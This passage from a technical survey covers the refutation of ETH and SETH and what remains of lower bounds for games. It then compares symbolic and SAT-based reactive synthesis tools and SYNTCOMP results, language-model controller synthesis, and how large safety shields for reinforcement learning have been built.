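steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is also false. It held that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT, where each clause has up to k variables, cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH refutes SETH. OpenAI's algorithm contradicts SETH directly as well, because it achieves the same kind of running time for every fixed k.

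In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^c)) steps. The hierarchy theorem already proves a bound of this form for EXPTIME-complete problems. For succinct safety games with v latches, even the counterpart of the original ETH, the 2^(εv) bound, is a theorem.

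### What remains of the bounds for games

Any lower bound that depends on SETH no longer has a valid premise. The proof of the bound for sparse graphs assumes the orthogonal vectors conjecture. That bound was often described as depending on SETH, but SETH served only as evidence for the conjecture.

A reduction that Ryan Williams published in 2005 connects SETH to the orthogonal vectors problem. It splits the n variables of a formula into two halves and lists all 2^(n/2) assignments to each half. Each half-assignment becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 1 if the half-assignment leaves that clause unsatisfied and 0 otherwise. Two half-assignments, one from each list, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. With N = 2^(n/2), an algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in N^(2−ε) steps would therefore decide satisfiability in about 2^((1−ε/2)n)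 steps, which SETH rules out.

The reduction turns fast algorithms for orthogonal vectors into fast algorithms for SAT, but not the reverse. The refutation of SETH therefore leaves the orthogonal vectors conjecture open, but the result that *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* cites as evidence for the conjecture no longer supports it.

Two related hypotheses were refuted in the same month, one about 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to 0) and one about APSP (finding the shortest paths between all pairs of vertices in a graph). In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, Josh Alman and Williams (2026) present algorithms, based on a proof by an Anthropic model, that take O(n^1.9992) steps for 3SUM and O(n^2.9995) for APSP. The bounds for games do not depend on either hypothesis, but the method is closely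 related to their assumptions because it computes selected entries of a product of two long, thin matrices, and each entry can be used to tell whether two vectors are orthogonal.

The method still does not refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. For vectors of length D, it handles at most N²/√D selected pairs, whereas the conjecture concerns all N² pairs. It also saves only a factor of about D^0.063, which is far less than the N^ε needed when D is close to log N.

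The triangle hypothesis survives for a different reason, which is that the new algorithms are not combinatorial. Alman and Williams also refute the Exact Triangle hypothesis, which concerns triangles whose edge weights add up to a given number, but their algorithm modifies a fast matrix multiplication method. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), in Computational Complexity, reports an OpenAI algorithm that multiplies n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and it is not combinatorial either. It finds triangles equally fast, since the square of a graph's matrix shows which pairs of vertices are joined by a two-edge path, and one more edge between them completes a triangle. The n³ bound for games never applied to such methods. Another version of the triangle hypothesis covers them, but the best bound it can now give is about n^2.25, down from about n^2.37.

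Both premises remain open, though what happened to 3SUM and APSP is a reason to trust them less. Gasarch points out that a fast algorithm for SAT would give one for every problem in NP, while only 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to 3SUM. Because safety games are P-complete, P ≠ NC has the same kind of support as P ≠ NP.

A refutation may also have little practical effect. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n². Improving the m² bound for games by the same margin would refute the conjecture, but users of synthesis tools would not notice the difference.

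### Exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables

The gap between theory and practice is far larger for ETH. Even if the hidden constant in the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm were 1, the exponent for a formula with 2^100 variables would be about 0.66n, barely better than the 0.69n of the 1985 algorithm. The real constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything other than try every assignment. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. The version with the best proved bound tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

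The algorithm therefore refutes ETH but does not speed up solving any formula that a computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers.

Lower bounds need the same caution. If the reduction from D's problem cubes the length of the input, the theorem gives a bound of about 2^(M^(1/3)) steps, which is only about 1,000 steps for an input of 1,000 symbols. The corresponding doubly exponential bound has 309 digits at that length. But both bounds are guaranteed only for infinitely many inputs, not for all of them, and the theorem does not show how long the shortest of these inputs is.

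Some lower bounds apply to inputs of a specific size. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that any circuit that decides the truth of all WS1S formulas of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 gates. WS1S is a close relative of the logic in Büchi and Landweber's solution to Church's problem. To get a similar figure for safety games or LTL, someone would have to work out every constant in the reductions.

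## How do solvers handle games too large to write out, and how far do they get?

The lower bounds for succinct games and LTL hold for infinitely many inputs, but a solver only has to handle the inputs people give it, and many of these have a regular structure. Solvers exploit this structure by computing with formulas instead of lists of states, or by building only the part of the game needed to decide who wins.

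### Sets of states as decision diagrams

A symbolic algorithm stores a set of states as a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the states in the set. For example, if 100 latches hold a binary number whose lowest bit is x₀, the formula ¬x₀ describes all 2^99 states in which the number is even.

Solvers usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which Randal Bryant gave their modern form in 1986. A BDD is a flowchart in which each node tests one variable and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the variables in the same order and ends at "true" or "false". The program merges identical nodes and removes any node whose two arrows lead to the same place. For a given order, each set then has exactly one diagram, so the program can tell at once whether two sets are equal.

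A poor variable order can make the diagram exponentially larger. Consider the set of states in which two n-bit numbers a and b are equal. If the diagram tests a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, it only has to keep track of one bit at a time and needs 3n nodes. If it tests all of a before any of b, it has to keep track of n bits and needs 3 · 2^n − 3 nodes. For n = 20, the first order needs 60 nodes and the second over 3 million.

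### One backward step as a formula

In a circuit game with environment inputs u and controller inputs c, one pass of the attractor algorithm replaces the current set A with

A(q) ∨ ∃u ∀c A(δ(q, u, c)).

To compute A(δ(q, u, c)), the program takes the diagram for A and replaces each latch with its update function. It then removes the inputs one at a time. For a controller input c, it joins the versions of the formula with c = 0 and c = 1 using "and", because "for all c" requires both to hold. For an environment input, it joins the two versions using "or". It repeats these steps until the diagram stops changing. The final diagram, called a fixpoint, represents the set of lost states.

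The small tank with safe levels 1 to 3 needs only two bits, x₁ and x₀, for its level, and 00 stands for every level outside the safe range. The controller adds 3 units if c = 1 and nothing if c = 0. The environment then removes 2 units if u = 1 and 1 unit if u = 0. Since the controller moves first here, the quantifiers swap to ∀c ∃u. The algorithm starts with A₀ = ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₀.

| Level | The next level is in A₀ if | The next level is in A₁ if |
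|---|---|---|
| 1 | c = 0 | c = 0 or u = 1 |
| 2 | c ≠ u | (already lost) |
| 3 | c = 1 | c = 1 or u = 0 |

In the first pass, the environment can make u differ from c at level 2, whatever the controller does. At levels 1 and 3, the controller can choose a value of c that avoids A₀. The new set therefore contains levels 0 and 2 (binary 00 and 10), and its formula is A₁ = ¬x₀. In the second pass, the environment can reach A₁ from level 1 with u = 1 and from level 3 with u = 0. This gives A₂ = true, so every level is lost, which matches the result of the algorithm with counters. The diagrams for A₀, A₁ and A₂ have two, one and zero test nodes, so they get smaller as the set grows.

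### Large diagrams and long computations

Most sets of states have no short description in any format. A game with v latches has 2^(2^v) sets of states, but k bits can distinguish only 2^k of them, so a typical set takes about 2^v bits to store. Symbolic methods work only because the sets that arise in real designs have much shorter descriptions.

Multiplication is the standard example of a simple function with large diagrams. Suppose two n-bit numbers are stored in latches, and a state is unsafe if the middle bit of their product is 1. A circuit can compute this bit with a number of gates proportional to n². Bryant proved in 1991 that the BDD has exponential size under every variable order, and Philipp Woelfel later raised the bound to about 2^(n/2)/61 nodes, which is 70 million nodes for 64-bit numbers and 3 × 10^17 for 128-bit numbers. But a game with these unsafe states may be trivial.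 If both numbers start at 0 and never change, the controller always wins, yet a solver that represents the unsafe states as a BDD must still build the exponentially large diagram.

A computation can also be slow when all its diagrams are small. Suppose an n-bit counter goes up by 1 in every round and the only unsafe state is the highest value, 2^n − 1. The first pass adds 2^n − 2 to the set of losing states, the second adds 2^n − 3, and so on. After each pass, the set has the form "the counter is at least k", which needs a diagram of at most n nodes, but the algorithm takes 2^n − 1 passes, or about a billion for 30 bits.

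Every BDD-based solver needs either superpolynomially large diagrams or superpolynomially many operations on infinitely many games. Otherwise, it would decide succinct safety games in polynomial time, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

### Searching for a certificate

A controller can win without knowing the whole winning region. It is enough to find any set I that contains the starting state and no unsafe state, and that the controller can always stay in:

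for every q in I and every u, there is a c with δ(q, u, c) in I.

Such a set can be much simpler than the winning region. Suppose the counter starts at 0, goes up by 2 in every round and wraps around, so it never reaches 2^n − 1, which is odd. The attractor algorithm would still collect the odd values one at a time, which takes about half a billion passes for 30 bits. The set of even values is a certificate that a program can check in a single step.

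Some solvers look for these sets with a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment satisfying a formula or reports that none exists. They start with a candidate set, use the SAT solver to find a state from which the environment can force the play out of the set, and remove that state. They save work by generalising from that state to others. If the same argument works whatever the values of 90 out of 100 latches, they can remove 2^90 states at once. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, contrast the SAT-based methods of the tool Demiurge with those of LazySynt, which proposes candidate solutions, checks them by searching backwards and generates further constraints by searching forwards.

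For LTL specifications, a SAT solver can search for the controller itself. The synthesis program first translates the negated specification into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, with only a single exponential blow-up in size. A controller is correct if no run of this automaton on the controller's behavior visits accepting states infinitely often. The program fixes the number k of controller states and writes a propositional formula whose unknowns encode the output and next state for each controller state and input. Other unknowns assign a number to each reachable pair of controller state and automaton state. This number must never fall along a move, and it must rise whenever the automaton enters an accepting state. No reachable cycle can therefore contain an accepting state, because the number would have to rise forever. Any assignment that satisfies the formula gives a correct controller.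 If there is none, the program increases k and tries again.

This method, called bounded synthesis, works well when a small controller exists. The tool BoWSer implements it with SAT formulas, which need a separate part for each input combination in every controller state. Ten input bits therefore require 1,024 parts per state. The tool BoSy uses quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which are shorter because they can express "for all inputs" directly. However, deciding whether a QBF is true is PSPACE-complete, whereas SAT is NP-complete.

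### Limiting the number of visits

Filiot, Jin and Raskin use another version of bounded synthesis, which limits how often a run of the automaton may visit accepting states. The result is a safety game in which each state is a list of counts, one for each automaton state. If the controller can win from some list, it can also win from every list with lower counts, because it has more visits left. A solver therefore needs to store only the highest winning lists, which form an antichain, a set in which no list is below another. With ten automaton states and four possible values for each count, there are about a million lists, and a single one may represent all of them.

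Acacia bonsai, a tool of this kind, rarely needs a high limit for the formulas it solves quickly. Jacobs and colleagues report that its developers examined 667 competition formulas that it could solve within about a minute. A limit of 2 was enough for 546 of them, another 106 needed a limit between 3 and 5, and none needed more than 8. These figures leave out any formulas that the tool could not solve in that time because they need a high limit.

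### Building only part of the game

The most successful LTL tools of recent years use the deterministic parity automata that bounded synthesis was meant to avoid. Newer translations produce automata orders of magnitude smaller than those from Safra's construction. The tool Strix also starts solving the parity game while still building the automaton, and stops as soon as it has determined the winner.

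The solver can stop early because a controller strategy needs only one move at each controller state, although it must cover every move of the environment. If each player has two choices per round and no two histories lead to the same state, ten rounds produce about a million end states, but a controller strategy reaches only 1,024 of them. To test whether the controller has won, the solver treats every unexplored state as lost for the controller. If the controller still wins, it also wins the full game. To test whether the environment has won, the solver treats unexplored states as lost for the environment instead.

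The gain depends on exploring the right states first. In the newer automata, each state carries a formula for what remains to be satisfied. *SemML* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example ¬a ∨ GF(a ∧ X b). The controller can satisfy this formula at once by setting a to false, whereas setting a to true creates a permanent obligation. Strix ranks states by roughly the share of truth assignments that satisfy the remaining formula, ignoring what its temporal operators mean. The tool SemML ranks moves with decision trees learned from 1,000 generated formulas. A bad ranking slows the solver but cannot produce a wrong answer, because the solver still has to find a winning strategy in the part of the game it has built.

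No ranking helps on some specifications. Křetínský and colleagues point out that for many arbiters the solver has to explore nearly the whole state space.

Tools can also split an LTL specification before they build anything, much as others split a succinct game. If two parts concern different outputs, the tool can synthesize a separate controller for each, and the two controllers run side by side. The tool ltlsynt has done this since 2021. When the parts share outputs, some tools still translate them into automata separately and combine the results. This saves work in the translation, but the combined game can be as large as it would be without splitting.

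### The results of the synthesis competition

The reactive synthesis competition SYNTCOMP has compared these tools since 2014. Its first edition had five tools and was limited to safety games given as circuits (Jacobs, Bloem and colleagues, 2015, *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)*). Later editions added tracks for LTL, parity games and LTL on finite traces. The table gives the best result in each track for which figures are available since 2018, with a time limit of one hour per instance.

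| Track | Year | Instances | Best tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | 2018 | 286 | Strix | 267 (93%) |
| LTL | 2019 | 434 | Strix | 418 (96%) |
| LTL | 2020 | 434 | Strix | 424 (98%) |
| LTL | 2021 | 924 | Strix | 827 (90%) |
| LTL | 2025 | 1,586 | ltlsynt | 1,297 (82%) |
| Parity games, realizability | 2020 | 122 | Knor, Strix | 122 (100%) |
| Parity games, synthesis | 2021 | 303 | Knor | 276 (91%) |
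| Parity games, combinatorially hard | 2021 | 217 | Knor | 216 (over 99%) |

The figures up to 2021 come from Jacobs and colleagues, and those for 2025 from *Natural Synthesis* (2026). SemML came second in 2025, solving 1,295 instances, two fewer than ltlsynt. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) attributes SemML's loss to a technical defect. SemML had won in 2024 and Strix in 2023.

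Many instances belong to families with a parameter, such as the number of clients of an arbiter, and the organisers add larger members of a family when more than one tool solves the existing ones too easily. The falling percentages therefore do not mean that the tools got worse. Comparing 2019 with 2020 is fairer because the number of instances stayed the same. Between those years, ltlsynt improved from 361 solved instances to 398, and Strix from 418 to 424.

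The effect of symbolic methods is clearest in the parity track. Of the combinatorially hard games in 2021, the BDD-based version of Knor solved 216 and Strix solved 150. The other games in this track were easier. The organisers produced them by translating LTL formulas, and many formulas were dropped because the translation failed. The remaining automata were small, and participants reported that their solvers spent most of their time reading the input.

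SYNTCOMP's safety track, the closest to computing a shield, has the least recent results. No new or updated tools entered it after 2018, and the archive *Data, scripts, and results from SYNTCOMP 2024* (2024) covers only the other three tracks. The LTL track does not make up for this. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* uses 108 SYNTCOMP specifications from a class slightly broader than safety, and only 48 of them are syntactically safety formulas.

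### Which instances are hard?

Jacobs and colleagues compared the formulas that tools solved in 2021 with those they did not. Length is the number of characters in the fully bracketed formula. The figures cover 942 formulas, slightly more than the ranking does.

| Formulas | Number | Median length | Shortest to longest | Median inputs | Median outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded synthesis succeeded | 761 | 720 | 23 to 74,236 | 4 | 3 |
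| Bounded synthesis failed | 181 | 1,403 | 116 to 330,512 | 6 | 5 |
| Parity-game tools succeeded | 842 | 786 | 23 to 17,416 | 4 | 3 |
| Parity-game tools failed | 100 | 3,282 | 261 to 330,512 | 10 | 6 |

Unsolved formulas are typically longer and have more variables. The number of inputs seems to matter most for the parity-game tools, whose unsolved formulas have a median of 10 inputs, compared with 4 for solved ones. The formulas that bounded synthesis failed to solve have fewer inputs but more deeply nested temporal operators.

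Length alone is a poor predictor of whether a tool will solve a formula, though. Bounded synthesis solved a formula of 74,236 characters, while the parity-game tools all failed on one of 261 characters. The two approaches also fail on different formulas. Of the 869 formulas that at least one tool solved, bounded synthesis failed on 108 and the parity-game tools all failed on 27. These group comparisons do not separate the effects of length, nesting and inputs, which tend to grow together within a family.

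For the instances of 2024, Křetínský and colleagues found that the parameter largely determines whether a tool can solve an instance. Raising it by one often more than doubles the number of states. A typical family therefore has many instances that every tool solves within seconds, a few that only some tools solve, and many more that none can solve. In their own experiment with a 30-minute limit, SemML solved 1,000 of 1,111 instances and Strix solved 978. Both tools solved 815 of them in under ten seconds, and neither solved 84. Rankings change slowly because of this exponential growth, since even a solver ten times faster may gain only one or two instances per family.

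### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of the competition's instances come from participants' research, published papers, or programs that vary existing specifications. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes a set of 250 that the organisers selected to cover all classes and levels of difficulty. A solved share of 82% or 98% therefore depends on how many large instances the organisers include. It does not estimate how often an engineer's specification would be solvable, and it does not test the worst case.

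The sample has other biases. Křetínský and colleagues note that many unrealizable instances are realizable designs with a contradiction inserted at a chosen depth. A tool can solve such an instance by finding that one contradiction. The families of such instances are numerous but similar, so a ranking rule that suits one family can change the overall result.

The same researchers also tested the tools on 200 formulas that they generated by combining common specification patterns at random. They kept only formulas whose automata have more than 20,000 states. SemML solved 83 of these and Strix solved 30, while 117 were solved by neither. SemML's success rate fell from 90% on the competition's instances to 42%, even though the patterns came from realistic specifications. This selection is biased in the opposite direction, because it excludes every formula with a small automaton.

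### Language models that guess the controller

In 2026 *Natural Synthesis* overtook the competition's tools with a method that builds neither an automaton nor a game. A language model receives the specification and writes either a circuit in the hardware language Verilog or, to show that the specification is unrealizable, a strategy for the environment. A model checker tests the answer and returns a counterexample if it is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the 1,586 instances from 2025 at the first attempt and 1,467 (92%) after two rounds of corrections. Of the 57 families' largest instances, it solved 41 on average without corrections, while ltlsynt and SemML solved 19 each.

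Two months earlier, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, had reached the opposite conclusion. In their experiments, specialised tools beat an open model with 32 billion parameters and did about as well as GPT-5 or better. They ran GPT-5 only once per instance, without counterexamples. *Natural Synthesis* also attributes the difference to larger reasoning budgets, using Verilog instead of individual gates, and including unrealizable specifications. In its own results, reasoning matters most, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 instances with reasoning switched off.

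One of the specifications, a completion detector with 27 clients, shows why the method can work. The detector has to signal once every client has finished since the last signal. It must track which clients have already finished, so every correct controller needs about 2^27, or 134 million, states, and an algorithm that lists the states has to produce all of them. In Verilog, the controller is about a dozen lines of code that store 27 bits, and the same lines work for any number of clients. The language model can write these lines because the problem has a short solution of a familiar kind. The model may also have seen similar designs in training, since the instances are public, although the experimenters removed all names and comments.

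Checking a circuit is far easier in theory than synthesizing one, but it has become the bottleneck. Many of the 119 unsolved instances failed because the model checker ran out of time, so some of those circuits may be correct. The method also cannot finish if the model always produces incorrect circuits. A conventional solver with enough time and memory eventually decides every instance, and the doubly exponential lower bound applies to any procedure with that guarantee.

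## How large are the shields that have been built for reinforcement learning?

Researchers have built shields for models with a few dozen to about a trillion (10^12) states. The small ones often take seconds to compute. To build the large ones, designers split the model into parts, limited the shield's lookahead or estimated some of its moves, and these steps can change what the shield guarantees.

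### Small models of large environments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The shield for the water tank, whose game had 602 states, took less than a second to compute. The shield for a robot on a 9 × 9 grid took 2 seconds. The robot had to avoid crashes and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. The shield for a 15 × 9 grid took only 0.6 seconds, perhaps because its specification had no rule about bombs and so needed a smaller automaton.

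Two other environments were much larger than the models used to build their shields. In one, a simulated car drives around a block in an area of 480 × 480 pixels. The car has a huge number of possible positions and headings, but the shield's only input is which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall. Synthesizing this shield took 2 seconds. In the other, the Atari game Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine and receives images of the screen, while the shield uses the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers on board. The shield makes the submarine surface before the oxygen runs out and stops it from surfacing early without any divers. It doesn't protect the submarine from enemies, because neither rule covers them.

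These shields are exact for their models, but someone has to write the models. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

### PAC-MAN in 269,426 pieces

Jansen and colleagues built a much larger shield for the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model of the classic maze has about 10^50 states. Leaving out the dots, which do not affect safety, reduces this to about 10^12. That is a reduction by a factor of 10^38, the same as removing about 126 yes-or-no variables.

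A table with one byte for each of the remaining states would still need a terabyte. Jansen and colleagues therefore computed the risk over only the next ten steps. They could then treat each decision separately, using a model of about a million states that contained only what could happen within those steps. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the probabilities.

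The largest maze has 27 × 25 cells and four ghosts. Its shield took 269,426 separate computations of about 0.07 seconds each, or 19,941 seconds (about five and a half hours) in total on one processor core. Memory was not a problem, and splitting the computations across four cores could cut the time to about 83 minutes.

Computing the ten-step risk separately for each ghost can change the result, although splitting it by decision does not. The value of an action is calculated for a player who moves as safely as possible afterwards, and the safest moves may differ from ghost to ghost. Suppose one ghost approaches from each end of a corridor. The player can escape either ghost by running towards the other, so both separate computations give a low risk, even though the player cannot escape both.

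In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four, the agent never won, even with the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot stop several ghosts from encircling the player. Treating the ghosts separately may add to this problem.

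Jansen and colleagues also estimated the model of the ghosts. They counted how often the ghosts made each move in small mazes and used these frequencies as probabilities.

In a second task, a forklift has to avoid other forklifts in a warehouse. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, which all the forklifts have to pass through. Shielding eight crossings raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%, and shielding more had little further effect.

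Newer probabilistic shields do some of this work while the agent runs. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), a query to the shield takes less than 4 milliseconds on average, even in episodes of 200 steps.

### Dividing the work among several agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two agents on their grid maps, because the joint model grows so quickly with the number of agents. Each of their factored shields covers one block of the map and controls the agents inside it. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise has to wait.

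The size of a block's game does not depend on the size of the map. In a block of 5 × 5 cells, each of four agents is either in one of the 25 cells or outside the block, which gives 26^4 = 456,976 combinations. All the shields in the study took less than two minutes to compute. One task with four agents had about 14,400 collisions over 20,000 training episodes without shields and none with them.

Agents can lose time waiting at borders. On one of four maps, the average reward was 74 with a central shield and 38 with ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' factored shields, though the difference was less than 5 on the other three maps. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) points out that the method also saves little if many agents meet in the same block.

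Brorholt and colleagues' own method gives each agent a separate shield, and the shields do not communicate. In their main example, a line of cars has to keep every gap between 0 and 200 metres. A shield that knows only about its own car and the one in front cannot guarantee this, because the car behind might crash into its car and bring it to a halt. The method therefore lets each shield assume that the car behind will not cause a crash, which that car's own shield guarantees. Each guarantee depends only on those of cars further back, so the argument is not circular.

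One such shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and copies of it can protect a line of ten cars. The researchers stopped computing a central shield for only three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate ones took 3 seconds.

The failure with three cars is probably due as much to the program used as to the problem. If speeds come in steps of 2 metres per second and gaps in whole metres, the game has about 51,000 states with two cars and about 162 million with three. Each car has three possible accelerations, so the three-car game has at most 27 moves per state, or about 4 billion in total. An efficient version of the linear-time algorithm could handle that many on a large computer. With ten cars, the game has about 5 × 10^32 states, too many for any program to list.

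For a chemical plant with ten connected production units, the separate shields took less than a second to compute. Each unit must avoid overflowing, and some can avoid running dry only if their suppliers do not run dry. Brorholt and colleagues wrote these assumptions about suppliers by hand and call finding them "an art". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of this work by searching for sets of local rules that together imply the global rule. The learning agents then choose among these sets.

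### Continuous states and the choice of grid

Position, speed and other continuous quantities have infinitely many values, so a shield for them needs a finite approximation. The usual method divides the range of each quantity into k intervals, so d quantities give a grid of k^d cells, which become the states of the game. For k = 100, two quantities give 10,000 cells, four give 100 million and six give 10^12. Halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells by 2^d.

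A coarse grid saves time but can make the shield useless. The game has a move from one cell to another if any point in the first can reach the second. A cell therefore counts as lost if every action could take some point in it to a lost cell, even if each point has a safe action. This error can spread until every cell counts as lost.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, reduce the error by choosing coordinates that suit the system's motion. In one example, the controller has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it from time to time. The height p and speed v of a falling ball change constantly, but its energy

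E = mgp + ½mv²

stays the same. For a ball of 1 kilogram at rest at a height of 8 metres, E is 78.5 joules. When the ball has fallen to 4 metres, it is moving at 8.9 metres per second, and E is still 78.5 joules. On a grid for E and v, the ball therefore stays in the same row until it bounces or the controller hits it.

Let f be the function that converts the old coordinates into the new ones, and let δ give the successors of a point in the old coordinates. To find where action a can lead from a new cell C, the program computes

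f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a)).

In other words, it converts the cell back to the old coordinates, applies the action and converts the result to the new coordinates.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and speed | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
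| Cart balancing a pole | Angle and adjusted angular speed | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The satellite's new shield is also less strict. The old one blocked a wide area around the central obstacle, even though the satellite could have orbited there safely.

Even with a better choice of coordinates, the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The satellite model has two coordinates, and its old grid had 176,400 cells, as many as a 420 × 420 square. A satellite in three-dimensional space needs six coordinates, three for position and three for velocity. With 420 intervals for each, the grid would have about 5.5 × 10^15 cells.

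For the cart, leaving out variables saves far more cells than changing the coordinates. The full state also includes the cart's position and speed, so a grid with 30 intervals per variable would have 30^4 = 810,000 cells. Position and speed don't affect whether the pole falls, and leaving them out reduces the grid to 30^2 = 900 cells.

Someone still has to find suitable coordinates. For the satellite and the ball, they came from physics. For the cart, Brorholt and colleagues computed a rough shield with a lookahead of only three steps and fitted a curve to its boundary. They then replaced the angular speed with its distance from this curve. A grid of 20 × 20 cells was too coarse in the original coordinates, where every cell was lost, but fine enough in the new ones.

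Even finding the moves between cells can be slow. For the ball's original grid, a method guaranteed to find every move took 41 hours, while sampling took 19 minutes. Sampling tests only some points in each cell, so it can miss a dangerous move. Brorholt and colleagues used sampling for all the shields in the table.

Some safety rules also need extra state variables. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) limits both velocity and acceleration. Estimating acceleration requires three successive positions, so the shield has to store earlier positions. The experiments had a 60-second time limit, and no instance ran out of memory within that time.

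### Shields for agents that see only part of the state

If the agent sees only part of the state, much smaller models become difficult, because the shield has to track sets of possible states. Carr and colleagues needed 6,314 seconds to compute a shield for a maze with 257 states, which have about 10^77 subsets. For a maze with 401 states, the computation did not finish within 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

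They then divided each model into parts by hand, such as the four quarters of the maze, and computed a shield for each part. The parts of the larger maze had 145 states, including some just across their borders, and the computation took 1,605 seconds. The agent may take an action only if the shield for every part it might be in permits that action.

Each part treats the states across its border as places where the play ends, so the neighbouring shield must be able to take over in every state where the agent might enter. Otherwise the agent could cross the border safely and then have no permitted action. To prevent this, Carr and colleagues compute each shield for a larger set of possible starting states than necessary, which can make it stricter than a shield for the whole model.

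The paper claims that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than other methods can, but its own results show smaller gains:

| Task | Largest model solved whole | Largest model solved in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 257 states | 401 states |
| Rover that has to refuel | 1,201 states | 4,609 states |
| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 states | 49,235 states |
| Evading a robot | 10,368 states | more than 16,391 states |

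The largest model in the last row was too big to build as a whole, so its exact size is unknown. Its grid has 16 × 16 cells, while the largest model solved whole has 8 × 8, so it has about 16 times as many pairs of positions for the agent and the robot.

Agents without a shield caused 3,153 violations during training, while agents with either the divided shields or the shields that Carr and colleagues computed for whole models caused none. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with the divided shields and 90% with the whole-model shields. After training, the success rate was 95% with both.

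### Learning the model during training

If no model is available, a program can learn one from the agent's experience. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that records the agent's actions and their results in a tree. The program merges two states if they have behaved the same way over a long enough sequence of steps. It then computes a shield for the resulting model and repeats the process as more data arrives. Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions the agent has never tried. Other untried actions count as safe, since the agent could not explore otherwise.

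In all seven test environments, this shield reduced the number of training episodes with accidents or other unwanted behaviour. The number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only by about 20% in a small grid world, from 6,996 to 5,623. The shield guarantees safety only in the limit, once the agent has explored every permitted action in episodes long enough to reach every state.

Learning the model also takes time. With a ready-made model, the shield for the water tank takes less than a second to compute. When Waga and colleagues learned the shield for a version of the same task, the total training time increased from 31 to 101 minutes. The largest increase in any of their environments was about two and a half hours.

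Recent work allows for errors in the learned model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for each transition probability and computes the shield from these ranges. Its guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a cautious estimate of the model. By default, it updates the shield every 1,000 episodes and looks 100 steps ahead.

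### Which reductions change the guarantee?

| Shield | Largest model | Time | What the guarantee covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank (Alshiekh and colleagues) | 602 states | under 1 s | All future steps, if the model is correct | Writing the model |
| PAC-MAN (Jansen and colleagues) | 10^12 states, in pieces of 10^6 | 5.5 hours | Estimated risk over ten steps | Number of states |
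| Four agents on a map (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Blocks of 5 × 5 cells | under 2 min | No collisions | Joint states, dividing the map |
| Ten cars (Brorholt and colleagues) | Two cars at a time | 6.5 s | Safe gaps between all cars | Finding the assumptions |
| Bouncing ball (Brorholt and colleagues) | 650 cells | 1.3 s | All future steps, if sampling missed no moves | Finding the coordinates |
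| Intercepting a robot (Carr and colleagues) | 49,235 states, in parts of 10,032 | 77 min | All future steps, if the model includes every possible move | Sets of possible states |
| Seven tasks with learned models (Waga and colleagues) | Grows during training | up to 2.5 hours extra | Safety only in the limit | Amount of experience |

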